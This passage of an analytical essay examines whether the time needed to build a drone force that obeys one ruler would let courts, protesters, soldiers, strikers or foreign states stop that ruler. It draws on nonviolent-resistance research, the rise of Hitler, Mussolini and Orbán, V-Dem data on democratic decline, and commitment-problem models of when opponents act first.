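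The odds of success have probably fallen since most of those campaigns. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65 percent in the 1990s and has been below 34 percent since 2010. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay) dates the start of the decline to 2001.

Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements. The average campaign in the 1990s involved 2.7 percent of the population at its peak, compared with 1.3 percent since 2010. Organizers can now gather a crowd quickly through social media, but they rely too much on marches and too little on strikes, and often lack an organization that can plan or negotiate. More than half of recent nonviolent movements also have a violent fringe, which makes repression easier to justify. Governments have adapted too, for instance by infiltrating movements and provoking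 them to violence, but Chenoweth finds less support for this explanation.

It matters which explanation is right. An opposition can fix poor organization, at least in principle, and might then do as well as the movements of the 1990s. If the main cause is that governments have become better at watching and dividing their opponents, AI will probably make things worse.

Chenoweth also found that campaigns succeed once 3.5 percent of the population takes part. In the United States that would be about 11.5 million people. In Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), Chenoweth imagined them refusing to cooperate for nine to 18 months. Even nine months is longer than the eight usable months. The threshold is also less certain than it sounds, because Bahrain's monarchy survived a proportionally larger movement in 2011, and because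 all the evidence for it comes from campaigns against rulers who needed human enforcers.

### Two days in Nepal and four months in Belarus

Some recent protests removed a government in a small fraction of three years, and others failed almost as fast.

| Protest | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal, 2025 | Prime minister resigned | 2 days |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Prime minister fled | 2 months from the first protests, 20 days from the first killings |
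| Belarus, 2020 | President stayed; mass marches faded | About 4 months |
| Myanmar, 2021 | Military rulers stayed; opponents took up arms | About 3 months |

In Nepal, young people marched on September 8, 2025, against corruption and a ban on social media platforms. Police killed 19 people that day. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day, as protesters set fire to the parliament.

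In Bangladesh, students began protesting in June 2024 against quotas for government jobs. The first people were killed on July 16, and the protesters eventually demanded that Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina resign. On the night of August 4, the army's commanders decided that their soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Hasina left the country the next day.

In Belarus, President Alexander Lukashenko claimed about 80 percent of the vote in August 2020, and crowds of 100,000 or more filled Minsk on several Sundays. Some policemen resigned, but the security forces as a whole stayed loyal. They detained tens of thousands of people, and by winter the large marches had stopped. Russia helped Lukashenko by lending money and promising a reserve of police. According to *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022), he had filled the security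 forces with personal loyalists, including his eldest son, long before the protests, and those forces had needed only a few days to break up the largest earlier protest, in 2006.

Myanmar's army seized power on February 1, 2021. Huge crowds marched, and doctors, railway workers and bank staff stopped work. Soldiers killed more than 500 people in two months. Some soldiers and policemen deserted, but mostly as individuals. By May the opposition was forming its own army.

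All four protests reached a turning point within months. Gates and colleagues observe that a nonviolent campaign ends quickly if the security forces either defect in large numbers or repress it brutally. Campaigns last long when neither happens, and a few long ones can raise the average a great deal. Suppose ten campaigns last 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 36, 60, 96 and 140 months. Their average length is three years, but six end within a year.

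A campaign also looks faster if the count covers only its final weeks and leaves out earlier years of protest. According to the news agency Pressenza, Tunisians toppled Ben Ali after 28 days of sustained protest that followed years of intermittent strikes and demonstrations, and Egyptians removed Mubarak after a decade of smaller protests. Students in Bangladesh had already fought the same job quotas in 2018.

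Kalin advises activists to consider building broad support before they do anything visible, because campaigns that start large tend to win sooner. If opponents begin organizing only when they notice an unchecked force, this preparation uses up part of the eight months. A country whose unions, parties and student groups are already organized could get much more out of the same delay.

### Foreign soldiers and foreign money

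Yahya Jammeh had ruled the Gambia for 22 years when he lost an election on December 1, 2016. He conceded, changed his mind, and rejected the result on December 9. ECOWAS, a bloc of West African states, sent presidents to negotiate with him and assembled a force on the border, most of it from Senegal, which surrounds the Gambia except on the coast. The troops crossed on January 19, 2017. Jammeh flew into exile on January 21, 43 days after he rejected the result.

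Eight months is ample time for a threat that works in six weeks. But Jammeh had a tiny army, and its commander had said publicly that his soldiers would not fight the foreign troops. The threat therefore worked partly because it gave soldiers a reason to defect. Jammeh might have held out longer with a few thousand drones that would fight however strong the other side was.

Foreign forces can also act within hours. When special forces tried to overthrow Benin's president on December 7, 2025, Nigerian airstrikes and an ECOWAS intervention helped loyal troops defeat them the same day, according to *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026). But Nigeria and ECOWAS were helping a president in office. Opponents of a ruler who is building an unchecked force would have to persuade foreign governments to act against the sitting leader they normally deal with.

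Economic pressure is slower and fails more often. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted about a third of the sanctions in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990) as at least partly successful. The successful ones took about three years on average, and the failures lasted about eight. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined their 40 successes in 1997 and accepted only five. He thought most of the others had succeeded because of military force or had not really succeeded. Even by the more generous count, successful sanctions took several times longer on average than the usable time.

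Stephan and Chenoweth found that sanctions did not affect the outcome of protest campaigns that faced a violent crackdown. Campaigns that openly received money or arms from a foreign state were more than three times as likely to succeed, and Kalin's team found that support from major powers shortened nonviolent campaigns. But foreign governments may prefer to back movements that look likely to win. Chenoweth concludes that campaigns have depended much more on mass participation and defections than on what foreign governments did.

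Sanctions could also slow production if the ruler imports parts. A ban on exporting motors, batteries or chips slows the factory even if it does not change the ruler's mind, just as component shortages slowed the Pentagon's small drones. If an embargo added three months to the rebuild delay after opponents had recognized the danger, they would have 11 usable months instead of eight. The ruler could avoid this by stockpiling parts first, and other countries might keep selling them.

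Foreign governments would find it harder to threaten a ruler with a large automated arsenal. Governments that send troops abroad worry about casualties, and cheap attack drones could inflict many. The ruler could fight on without losing soldiers, so a threat of heavy losses would have less effect. Still, small drones designed for crowd control could not do much against bombers or missiles. A powerful neighbor could probably destroy some of the drones and the factories that make them, if it were willing to accept retaliation and civilian deaths.

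Foreign military intervention, as in The Gambia, is an option only against weaker states. No foreign army would have invaded the United States, Russia or China even before automated weapons, because all three have nuclear weapons. Against weaker states, intervention is most useful early, while the automated arsenal is small and the ruler's own officers can still refuse to fight.

### Fewer soldiers who can refuse

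The closest precedent for enforcers who will not defect is a security force whose members depend entirely on one ruler. Chin and colleagues argue that such forces are more willing to shoot protesters, because their members expect to lose their privileges, or worse, if the ruler falls. They also argue that people who expect to be shot at are less likely to protest. Nearly 60 percent of the autocratic regimes they consider never faced a major nonviolent campaign.

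These loyalists often make poor soldiers, but dispersing a crowd may not require good ones. Chin and colleagues quote a former mercenary who served under one of Muammar Gaddafi's sons in Libya in 2011. He said his unit killed three or four people at the front of a crowd and everyone else ran away. But Gaddafi's forces split, and he lost power that year while NATO aircraft bombed his side. Machines that obey one person would not split unless somebody else gained control of them.

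Defection matters only while the ruler still needs people, so it matters less with each machine that enters service. Suppose a country's security forces have 100 equally strong units, and the ruler needs 40 of them to hold the capital. With no machines, more than 60 human units have to refuse orders before the ruler has too few to hold it. The table shows what happens as machines of equal strength replace human units.

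| Share replaced | Human units left | Refusals needed to stop the ruler | If all human units fight the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | More than 60 (67% of those left) | 90 against 10 |
| 50% | 50 | Refusal cannot stop the ruler | 50 against 50 |
| 90% | 10 | Refusal cannot stop the ruler | 10 against 90 |

When a tenth of the force is automated, defection still works much as it always has, although a somewhat larger share of the soldiers must defect. If half is automated, every soldier could go home and the ruler would still have more than enough force. To stop the ruler, the soldiers would have to fight the automated half at even odds, and most would probably prefer not to. If nine tenths is automated, the soldiers would lose even if they all fought.

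In general, if the ruler needs a fraction *n* of the force and machines make up a fraction *a*, the share of the remaining human units that must refuse is

(1 − *n*) / (1 − *a*).

If *n* is 40 percent, this reaches 100 percent when *a* is also 40 percent. From then on, refusal alone is useless, even though people still make up most of the force.

The later months of the eight usable ones in the earlier example are therefore less valuable than the first. Suppose the first machines enter service in month six and their number grows steadily, reaching 40 percent of the force in month 18. In month ten, when opponents finally agree on what is happening, about 69 percent of the human units would have to refuse. That share would rise to 82 percent in month 14 and 95 percent in month 17.

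Singh's account makes the late months look even worse for the opposition. An officer who thinks of refusing has to guess whether enough others will do the same. In a crisis, it is difficult but possible to believe that two thirds of them will, but hardly anyone would stake their life on 19 out of 20 refusing. Defections would probably stop well before they became mathematically useless, and people who expect no defections have less reason to join a protest.

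The force might not grow steadily, as it does in the example. A ruler might keep the machines in a warehouse and put them all into service in the same week. The ruler would then depend on soldiers until nearly the end, so defection would remain effective for longer, though opponents would see less of the buildup. Or the ruler might first replace the units that guard the palace and the television stations, in which case the first 10 percent of the machines could matter more than all the rest.

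Soldiers may also be unusually willing to refuse orders while the automated force is still being built. Neu (2018) found that armies are more likely to defect when a dictator has damaged their ability to do their job, as often happens when he creates rival forces. *Military Defection* (Dahl 2016) found more defections in regimes where rulers had used many different methods to protect themselves from their own forces. Soldiers watching machines take over their work have an obvious grievance, and some might attempt a coup before the machines are ready.

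The first month of the delay is therefore more useful to the opposition than the last. But opponents know least at the start, and there may not yet be a soldier's refusal to obey orders that they can rally around. A large early protest could change this by making the ruler choose between tolerating it and sending human troops against it. An early protest could also fail because it starts too small, and V-Dem researchers warn that mass mobilization sometimes strengthens a ruler. Kalin's advice to wait for broad support makes sense against an ordinary government, but if the government is automating its police, opponents who wait too long may win soldiers over only after the ruler has stopped needing them.

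### The people a ruler would still need

One objection is that a ruler with an automated force still needs people to repair the drones, collect the taxes and keep the electricity on, and all of these people can stop work. Stephan and Chenoweth found large-scale defections by security forces in only about 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns. They suggest that in several of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians and officials withdrew their support but the security forces did not defect.

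Chenoweth also gives the example of white business owners in South Africa, who began to support the movement against apartheid after waves of strikes, boycotts and international sanctions. Another example is Sudan in 2019, where unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the government. Groups like these would still exist if an automated force replaced every soldier.

Technicians have the most direct power over an automated force. If a force of 10,000 needed one technician for every 20 drones, 500 people could ground them all by refusing to work. Five hundred people can coordinate more easily than an army. But such a small group would also be easy to select, reward and guard, and robots may eventually do the repairs. It would help opponents to find out early who the technicians are.

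Officials and workers are far more numerous and harder to select for loyalty, but their pressure works more slowly. Strikers run out of money, often before the government does. In Belarus, strikes at large state factories in August 2020 faded within weeks as managers and police threatened the workers. Strikes by Myanmar's doctors, railway workers and bank staff badly disrupted the economy, but the generals stayed in power. In both countries the human enforcers mostly obeyed, and an unchecked automated force would guarantee roughly the same obedience.

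In the past, strikers and officials could hope that soldiers would join them. The half of successful campaigns without large-scale defections may still have succeeded partly because rulers feared defections, since a ruler who fears a mutiny may resign before one happens. The data don't show whether a ruler gave in to the strike itself or to the fear that the army might defect next.

How much a ruler needs workers also varies. A ruler who relies on taxes from a large modern economy cannot let it stop for long. One who exports oil or minerals needs far fewer people, and could use machines to guard the wells and the port. AI may further reduce the need for workers. It may replace officials sooner than electricians, because it has advanced further in office work than in physical repairs.

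But a strike can still succeed after the force is ready. Mutinies lose most of their value once the machines can operate without soldiers, while a ruler who needs a working economy will still need one after the rebuild delay ends. Drones can surround a power station and threaten its engineers, but the engineers can still bargain until machines can also run the station.

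## How quickly past rulers consolidated power

Courts, strikers and mutinous soldiers need time to stop a ruler, and the ruler can use that time to get rid of them. Past rulers have consolidated power at very different speeds. Adolf Hitler took 18 months to remove nearly every institution and person in Germany able to stop or replace him. Benito Mussolini took about four years in Italy and never removed the king, who eventually dismissed him. Viktor Orbán spent 16 years weakening the courts, the press and the fairness of elections in Hungary, and then lost an election.

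None of the three rulers had to wait for a factory to build a new force. Their dates can therefore show how long each remedy remained available, but not how long an automated force would take to build.

### Germany, 1933 to 1934

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on January 30, 1933. The Nazis held only three cabinet posts, including Hitler's own, and the government had no majority in the Reichstag, Germany's parliament. Hindenburg could dismiss Hitler at any time, and the army of about 100,000 men answered to Hindenburg.

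| Date | Days in office | What happened | Who could still stop Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 28, 1933 | 29 | After a fire at the Reichstag, a decree suspends civil liberties and police arrest thousands of Communists | Voters, Reichstag, unions, president, army |
| March 5 | 34 | The Nazis and their allies win a narrow majority | Reichstag (by denying him two thirds), unions, president, army |
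| March 23 | 52 | The Reichstag passes the Enabling Act | Unions, president, army |
| May 2 | 92 | Storm troopers occupy the union offices | President, army |
| July 14 | 165 | The Nazi party becomes the only legal one | President, army |
| June 30, 1934 | 516 | Hitler has rivals and critics killed | President, army |
| August 2 | 549 | Hindenburg dies, Hitler takes over his powers, and soldiers swear loyalty to Hitler personally | Army, by breaking its oath |

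The Enabling Act let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, even laws that violated the constitution. It needed two thirds of the votes cast and passed by 444 to 94. Arrests and threats had kept away all 81 Communist members and some of the Social Democrats, and storm troopers crowded the building. The act would still have narrowly failed, with about 65 percent of the vote, if the two Catholic parties had joined the Social Democrats in opposing it. They voted for it after Hitler promised to respect the churches and the courts.

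A general strike had helped defeat a coup in Berlin within five days in 1920, so the unions had a precedent for acting on their own. But in 1933 about six million Germans were out of work and could have replaced strikers. Many union and Social Democratic leaders also wanted to wait until Hitler clearly broke the law, but he kept gaining power through decrees and votes that looked legal. The Communists and Social Democrats distrusted each other too much to act together, much as the French left had distrusted the royalists in 1851.

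Hitler faced no delay in building a loyal force, because his party already had its storm troopers when he took office. Within a month, his ally Hermann Göring had made tens of thousands of storm troopers and other nationalists auxiliary policemen in Prussia, the largest state. The storm troopers could terrorize opponents but were no match for the regular army. By 1934 the generals wanted them brought under control because their leader, Ernst Röhm, hoped to absorb the army into his force. By most accounts, President Hindenburg and the defense minister warned Hitler that the army might take over if he didn't control them.

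Hitler gave the generals what they wanted. Starting on June 30, the SS, a smaller Nazi force, killed at least 85 people, including Röhm, and the army provided weapons and transport. Two generals were among the dead, but their colleagues accepted the killings and swore the new oath a month later.

Seventeen months after Hitler's appointment, the army was still strong enough to make him turn on his own followers in the SA. A ruler with an unchecked automated force would have had no reason to bargain with the army. But the generals used their strength to destroy a rival, so the episode is weak evidence that officers who still have power over a ruler will use it to protect anyone else.

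### Italy, 1922 to 1926

In October 1922 Mussolini's Fascists marched on Rome. The prime minister asked King Victor Emmanuel III to declare martial law, and the garrison could probably have dispersed the marchers. The king refused to sign the decree and on October 29 invited Mussolini to form a government.

The Fascists held only 35 of the 535 seats in the Chamber of Deputies, so parliament could have brought the government down, but it gave Mussolini emergency powers for about a year. In early 1923 he turned the party's Blackshirts into a state-paid militia that took its orders from him and at first swore no oath to the king. That autumn parliament passed a law giving two thirds of the seats to the leading list if it won at least a quarter of the vote. Mussolini's list won about 65 percent of the vote in April 1924, after a violent campaign.

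On May 30 the Socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti denounced the election in the Chamber. On June 10 a gang with links to Mussolini's office kidnapped and murdered him. The outrage seemed close to bringing down the government. More than 100 opposition deputies walked out of parliament and refused to return until the government restored the rule of law, a protest known as the Aventine Secession.

The opposition deputies who had left parliament hoped the king would dismiss Mussolini. The king was waiting for parliament to act, but they were the deputies most likely to make it do so. The Communists proposed a general strike, but the other parties refused, partly because they feared a revolution. In late December a newspaper published a statement by Mussolini's former press chief that implicated Mussolini in political violence, but the king still did nothing.

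On January 3, 1925, Mussolini told the Chamber that he took responsibility for everything that had happened, and challenged its members to impeach him. Nobody did, and the police began closing opposition groups and newspapers. The opposition had had 207 days since the murder, almost as long as the eight usable months in the earlier example. There was hardly any recognition lag, since everyone knew about the crime and most people suspected who was behind it. The time ran out because everyone who could have acted was waiting for somebody else to do it.

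In November 1926 Mussolini's government dissolved the opposition parties, and the Chamber expelled the deputies who had walked out. The king could still dismiss Mussolini, but did so only in July 1943, after the Allies had landed in Sicily and Mussolini's own party council had turned against him. Police arrested Mussolini as he left his meeting with the king. His militia barely resisted, but an unchecked automated force might have resisted more.

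### Hungary, 2010 to 2026

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote in April 2010 and two thirds of the seats, which was enough to change the constitution without votes from other parties. Within two years it had narrowed the powers of the Constitutional Court, set up a new media regulator, adopted a new constitution and rewritten the election law.

The opposition had too few votes to block any of this, and the courts were sometimes too slow. The government lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. The Constitutional Court struck down the change in July 2012, and the European Union's highest court ruled against it in November. By then the government had filled many of the posts, and most of the judges never returned to their old positions.

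In 2014 Fidesz again won two thirds of the seats, with only 45 percent of the vote. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), classifies Hungary as having been an electoral autocracy since 2018, meaning that it holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair enough for a democracy. The opposition could still campaign, and it ran in every election. It lost badly in 2022, even though most of its parties had united behind one candidate.

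Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, broke with the party in 2024 and took over a small party called Tisza. In April 2026 Tisza won more than two thirds of the seats, and Orbán conceded.

Magyar's two-thirds majority matters because Fidesz had written many of its policies into the constitution and into laws that only such a majority can change. His government can rewrite those laws, although officials Orbán appointed may slow it down. In Poland, the coalition that replaced Law and Justice in 2023 had a smaller majority and could not override a presidential veto, and *Democracy Report 2026* found that Poland was still less democratic two years later than it had been in 2015. Property in Hungary will take longer to recover, because Orbán's allies own much of the press and his government put most public universities under foundations run by boards it chose. An automated force that obeyed only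 Orbán would have been even harder to take over, because Magyar would have needed him or the technicians to hand over access.

### An 18-month build in each country

Suppose each of these rulers had started building an unchecked automated force on the day he took office, and the rebuild delay was 18 months.

| Country | Force ready | Chances to stop the ruler before then | Chances that came later |
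|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | July 30, 1934 | March 1933 election and Enabling Act vote; dismissal by Hindenburg | Mutiny |
| Italy | Late April 1924 | Parliamentary votes in 1922 and 1923; April 1924 election | Matteotti crisis; dismissal by the king in 1943 |
| Hungary | Late November 2011 | Street protests and early lawsuits | Elections in 2014, 2018, 2022 and 2026 |

In Germany, the delay would not have helped Hitler's opponents in parliament after his 52nd day in office. Hindenburg could have dismissed Hitler at any point during the build, since he died three days after the force would have been ready, but he didn't want to. The Italian parliament would have held several votes during the delay, but at that time many of its members still thought they could control Mussolini. Most of the country turned against him about six weeks after the force would have been in service. Hungary would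 have had no national election during the build, and the one that removed Orbán would have come more than 14 years after the force was ready.

The dates suggest that even a long delay can fall outside the period when people are ready to act. History might have gone differently if these rulers had been building an automated force. The German generals who objected to Röhm's storm troopers, for example, would probably have objected to a fleet of drones too.

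### How often a declining democracy breaks down

Germany, Italy and Hungary are famous partly because their rulers consolidated so much power. Nord and Lindberg's broader sample includes 99 episodes of autocratization that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, 64 of them since 1994. Fifteen were still under way, and roughly 80 percent of the other 84 ended in the breakdown of democracy.

The episodes come from V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which scores each country from 0 to 1 every year. Under the rules in *Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020), an episode starts when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It ends when the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or when five years pass without another fall of 0.01.

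Under these rules, democracy has broken down if the country becomes a closed autocracy, which holds no meaningful multiparty elections. It has also broken down if experts rate the country an electoral autocracy when it holds an election, or for five years in a row.

The data therefore include a country that slides from 0.80 to 0.69 but not one that slides from 0.80 to 0.72, even if the second country's leader was trying to become a dictator. Attempts that fail early tend to be left out. The 80 percent figure is the chance of breakdown once a decline is substantial, and the chance that any given attempt succeeds is probably lower.

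The breakdown rate would fall to about 68 percent if all 15 democracies in unfinished episodes survived, and rise to about 83 percent if none did.

A democracy's survival can also be temporary. Boese and colleagues list Benin as having averted breakdown in 2012, but its democracy broke down in 2019. In January 2025, Nord and Lindberg cited the United States as a recent example of a democracy resisting breakdown. Fourteen months later, *Democracy Report 2026* listed it among the countries in decline again.

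V-Dem's researchers disagree on how many democracies have averted breakdown. Boese and colleagues counted 19 among the 84 episodes that had finished by 2019, or 23 percent. Nord and Lindberg, with four more years of data, counted nine, or 11 percent. Nord and Lindberg's count is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown rate, which implies about 17. It seems safest to say that between a tenth and a quarter of democracies in serious decline have avoided breaking down.

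### Recoveries after breakdown

Many democracies that break down later recover. According to Nord and Lindberg, 46 percent of the episodes of decline that began in democracies ended in a recovery after breakdown, and the reversal came on average within five years of the start of the decline. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) covers every reversal up to 2022. Of the 44 reversed declines that began in democracies, 39 were reversed after democracy had broken down.

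These figures could reassure the opponents of a ruler with human enforcers, because past opponents often recovered after losing the first fight. They are much less reassuring if the ruler has an unchecked automated force, because nearly all the recoveries happened while rulers still needed soldiers to obey them and officials to run the state.

In 100 finished episodes with V-Dem's proportions, democracy would survive in 20 and break down in 80. It would later recover in 46 of those 80, leaving 34 lasting losses. The number of lasting losses would rise to 57 if an automated force prevented half of the recoveries, and to 80 if it prevented all of them.

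Whether an automated force would prevent such reversals depends on how they came about. Many of the early ones took place in European countries that Nazi Germany and its allies had occupied and other armies then liberated. Small drones would not have prevented those liberations. Other reversals followed coups whose leaders held elections within a few years, as in Turkey after 1980. Officers who meant to hand back power might do so whatever weapons they had.

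Rulers who lose elections are a harder case. In Zambia, Edgar Lungu's government had cracked down on its opponents for years, but he left office after losing the 2021 election. Orbán also left after losing in 2026. Neither result proves that the loser would have used force if he could have relied on it. Some rulers leave because they value their reputations, want to avoid a civil war or expect to win next time. Others leave because they doubt that the army would fight for them, and an automated force would remove that doubt. The data don't show how many rulers belong in each group, so it is too pessimistic to assume that automation blocks every late recovery.

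The timing of past reversals does little to help opponents. In the average reversal, democracy declined for 2.9 years, stayed low for 2.4 and then took 3.7 years to recover. A ruler who started an 18-month build when the decline began would have the force almost four years before the recovery started. Even if the ruler waited until the decline ended, the force would be ready about 11 months before the recovery. These averages include countries that were already autocracies, so they are only a rough guide.

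The average of five years also partly reflects the definition. *When Autocratization is Reversed* counts a recovery as part of the same episode only if it starts within five years of the end of the decline. Argentina's military government of 1966 just met this limit, and the one that took power in 1976 missed it by a year, although both lasted about seven years. Italy after Mussolini and Chile after Augusto Pinochet don't count either. Some of the 34 losses in the example would therefore also recover eventually, and a force that outlasted its ruler could threaten those later recoveries too.

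For these reasons, opponents of a ruler who is building an unchecked force can learn more from democracies that never broke down than from those that did. They may not get a second chance, so they need to know how opponents in those democracies succeeded the first time.

Boese and colleagues used a two-stage statistical model to estimate what makes a serious democratic decline start, based on 3,759 years of democratic government, and what makes it end in breakdown, based on 330 years of decline. Strong legislatures and strong courts were both linked to a lower risk that a decline would start. Once it had started, only strong courts, of the two, were linked to a lower risk of breakdown, as Nord and Lindberg also concluded. Wealth, like a strong legislature, was linked only to a lower risk that a decline would start. Democratic neighbors and a long history of democracy were linked mainly to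 a lower risk of breakdown.

So a legislature seems to help most before a decline begins, and opponents who want to use one against an automated force should probably do so before any sign of trouble. But 330 years of decline is a small sample and includes only a handful of democracies that survived. Whatever keeps courts strong, such as officials who respect the law, may also protect democracy directly.

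### The speed of decline since 2023

Recent leaders have mostly taken years to weaken democracy, which gives opponents time to notice. The United States may be an exception. Its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which adds civil liberties and checks on the executive to the electoral measures, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. *Democracy Report 2026* compares how long this fall took with how long similar falls took under other governments.

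| Country | Leader | Time for a similar decline |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Donald Trump | 2 years, with most of the fall in 2025 |
| Hungary | Viktor Orbán | More than 4 years |
| Serbia | Aleksandar Vučić | 8 years |
| India | Narendra Modi | About 10 years |
| Turkey | Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | About 10 years |

The United States was still a democracy by V-Dem's classification at the end of 2025. V-Dem updates its scores for the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 scores still reflect the 2024 election. The next update, for 2026, will cover the November midterms.

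The measure of how well Congress checks the president fell most steeply, from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while the measure for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Legislative committees are among the few outsiders who can demand to see whether a weapon's software still contains an approval step. If a legislature stops asking questions within a year, hardly anyone may be able to inspect an 18-month build during its last six months.

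The exact size of the fall is uncertain. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the American score in 2025, with a 68 percent chance that the true value lies inside it. Even the top of that range is well below the best estimate for 2024, 0.75. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores since 1789 showed a larger one-year drop. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

A rapid decline does not mean that a leader is building an unchecked force, and the other four leaders consolidated much of their power without one. But the comparison suggests that opponents should not assume they have a decade, or even Orbán's four years, to work out what is happening.

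### How far to trust the scores

V-Dem's scores depend heavily on experts' opinions. Typically five or more experts on a country rate each feature of its politics, such as government censorship of the press, and a statistical model combines their answers. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that such ratings might exaggerate the worldwide decline of democracy. They suspected that experts who read constantly about democracy's troubles had started to rate their own countries lower. They found little sign of a global decline in measures that don't depend on judgment, such as how often governments lose elections.

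In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether gloom about the world makes experts more pessimistic about their own countries. About half of the 334 V-Dem experts in the test answered a question about democracy in the world before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. The first group was more pessimistic, with an average rating of 0.31 compared with 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better, but the difference could easily be chance.

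The researchers also asked about the quality of local restaurants. The experts who had first thought about world democracy were gloomier about them, at 0.63 against 0.71. So the question affected their mood, but they seem to have mostly kept that mood out of their judgments about democracy. Their ratings for V-Dem also tracked their views of their own country more closely than their views of the world.

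This only partly answers Little and Meng. The small difference was in the direction they predicted, and the uncertainty around it allows for an effect of up to 0.11. Changing the order of two questions also can't reproduce the effect of years of bad news. Only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part, and several of the researchers help to run V-Dem.

In a commentary printed in V-Dem's 2026 report, four of the project's five principal investigators defend the data but call some of the report's conclusions overstated. They say the start and end points of episodes, and the lines between types of government, are in many respects arbitrary. They also point out that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in liberal democracy from 2024 to 2025. But they agree with the report about the United States, whose fall they call "the big story".

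Errors of this kind would affect the breakdown rate more than the recent American figures. It is clear without a panel of experts that German democracy had ended by July 1933, but the date of Hungary's breakdown is a matter of judgment. A skeptic could argue that Hungary never stopped being a democracy, since its opposition won two thirds of the seats in 2026. V-Dem could reply that oppositions sometimes win unfair elections. If ten of the roughly 67 recorded breakdowns were really weakened democracies, the breakdown rate would drop from 80 to 68 percent, and some of the apparent recoveries would count as survivals instead.

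## How a visible delay changes what rulers and opponents do first

A delay that everyone can foresee changes how rulers and opponents act long before the first machine is ready. Some rulers may never start building an unchecked force because the work would take too long and attract too much attention. If a ruler does start, opponents may decide to act while they still can, by a coup if necessary. A ruler who expects a coup has a reason to arrest the likely plotters first.

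### Leaders who would seize power only if it were easy

Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many safeguards against a seizure of power. But it argues that the safeguards might still prevent most attempts, because many leaders may be opportunists who would act only if they happened to be in a position to succeed.

A delay could stop an opportunist even if the opposition is too slow or too divided to use the time. A president who acts on impulse, as Yoon may have done, would have to stay determined for the 18 months it takes to build the force.

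A delay also makes success less likely. Suppose that staying in power for life is worth 100 to a president and that a failed attempt costs 60, because it ends in prison. If *q* is the chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile when

100*q* > 60(1 − *q*), or *q* > 37.5 percent.

A president who already commands an unchecked force might put the chance of successfully seizing power at 90 percent. One who would first have to build the force, while courts and newspapers still work, might put it at 30 percent and give up the idea. The decision depends on how the president expects opponents to behave, so a delay can deter even if they would have done nothing.

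But some presidents have little to lose. If a president expects to go to prison after leaving office anyway, and the added loss from a failed attempt is only a tenth of the gain from a successful one, an attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above about 9 percent.

Forethought doesn't estimate how many leaders are opportunists. It would be hard to find out, because a leader who considers seizing power and decides against it rarely tells anyone.

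### Why opponents cannot rely on a promise

A ruler could announce the build and promise never to use the force at home. Opponents might accept this promise if they could trust it, but nothing would hold the ruler to it once the force was ready. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer an agreement to a fight, but one side will later have a reason to break the agreement, so the other doesn't accept it.

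James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses commitment problems to explain why countries attack rivals that are growing stronger. In his model, each side knows the other's strength and motives, and both know that war is wasteful. The declining side may still attack, even if it expects no invasion, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders risked a general war partly because Russia's army was growing. Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, but would have had little reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

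Opponents could reason the same way about a ruler who would never order a massacre. A ruler with an unchecked force might get most of what a dictator wants without using it. If the ruler demanded a third term or control of the courts, everyone who considered refusing would have to weigh the risk of a drone attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that such fights result from shifts in power that are both large and rapid, and found the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars. In his version of Fearon's model, a fight destroys a fraction *d* of whatever the two sides are fighting over, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side should fight now when

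Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If a fight would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the threshold for fighting is a rise of 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points, in the ruler's chance of winning. Suppose a ruler has a 50 percent chance of winning a confrontation today and will have a 90 percent chance when the new force is ready. If the whole 40-point increase comes at once, opponents should fight now. If it comes at five points a month for eight months, and the two sides can bargain again each month, no single increase is worth a fight, because the ruler can always offer opponents enough to keep the peace for another month.

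A slow build is therefore less likely to start a fight than a quick one. But opponents accept slightly worse terms each month and end up just as weak as they would after a quick build.

Power can also shift suddenly when the force is built slowly. Powell observes that giving up a little territory may matter a great deal if it includes a mountain pass. Removing the authorization check from thousands of drones already in service would be similar, because the ruler's strength would jump on the day the new software was installed.

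### When acting first is worth the risk

Suppose freedom is worth 100 to the opposition. Acting now succeeds half the time and costs 30 in lives and damage to the country's institutions, so its expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20. Waiting yields 100 if the ruler never abuses the force and 5 if the ruler does. If *p* is the chance of abuse, waiting is worth

100(1 − *p*) + 5*p* = 100 − 95*p*.

Acting now is better only if this is less than 20, which requires *p* to be above 80/95, or about 84 percent. In the earlier example, opponents who had seen their ruler order an attack on protesters and then buy many drones put the chance of a plot at 75 percent. That is below the threshold, so they should wait even if they were certain that a plot would lead to abuse.

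The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows.

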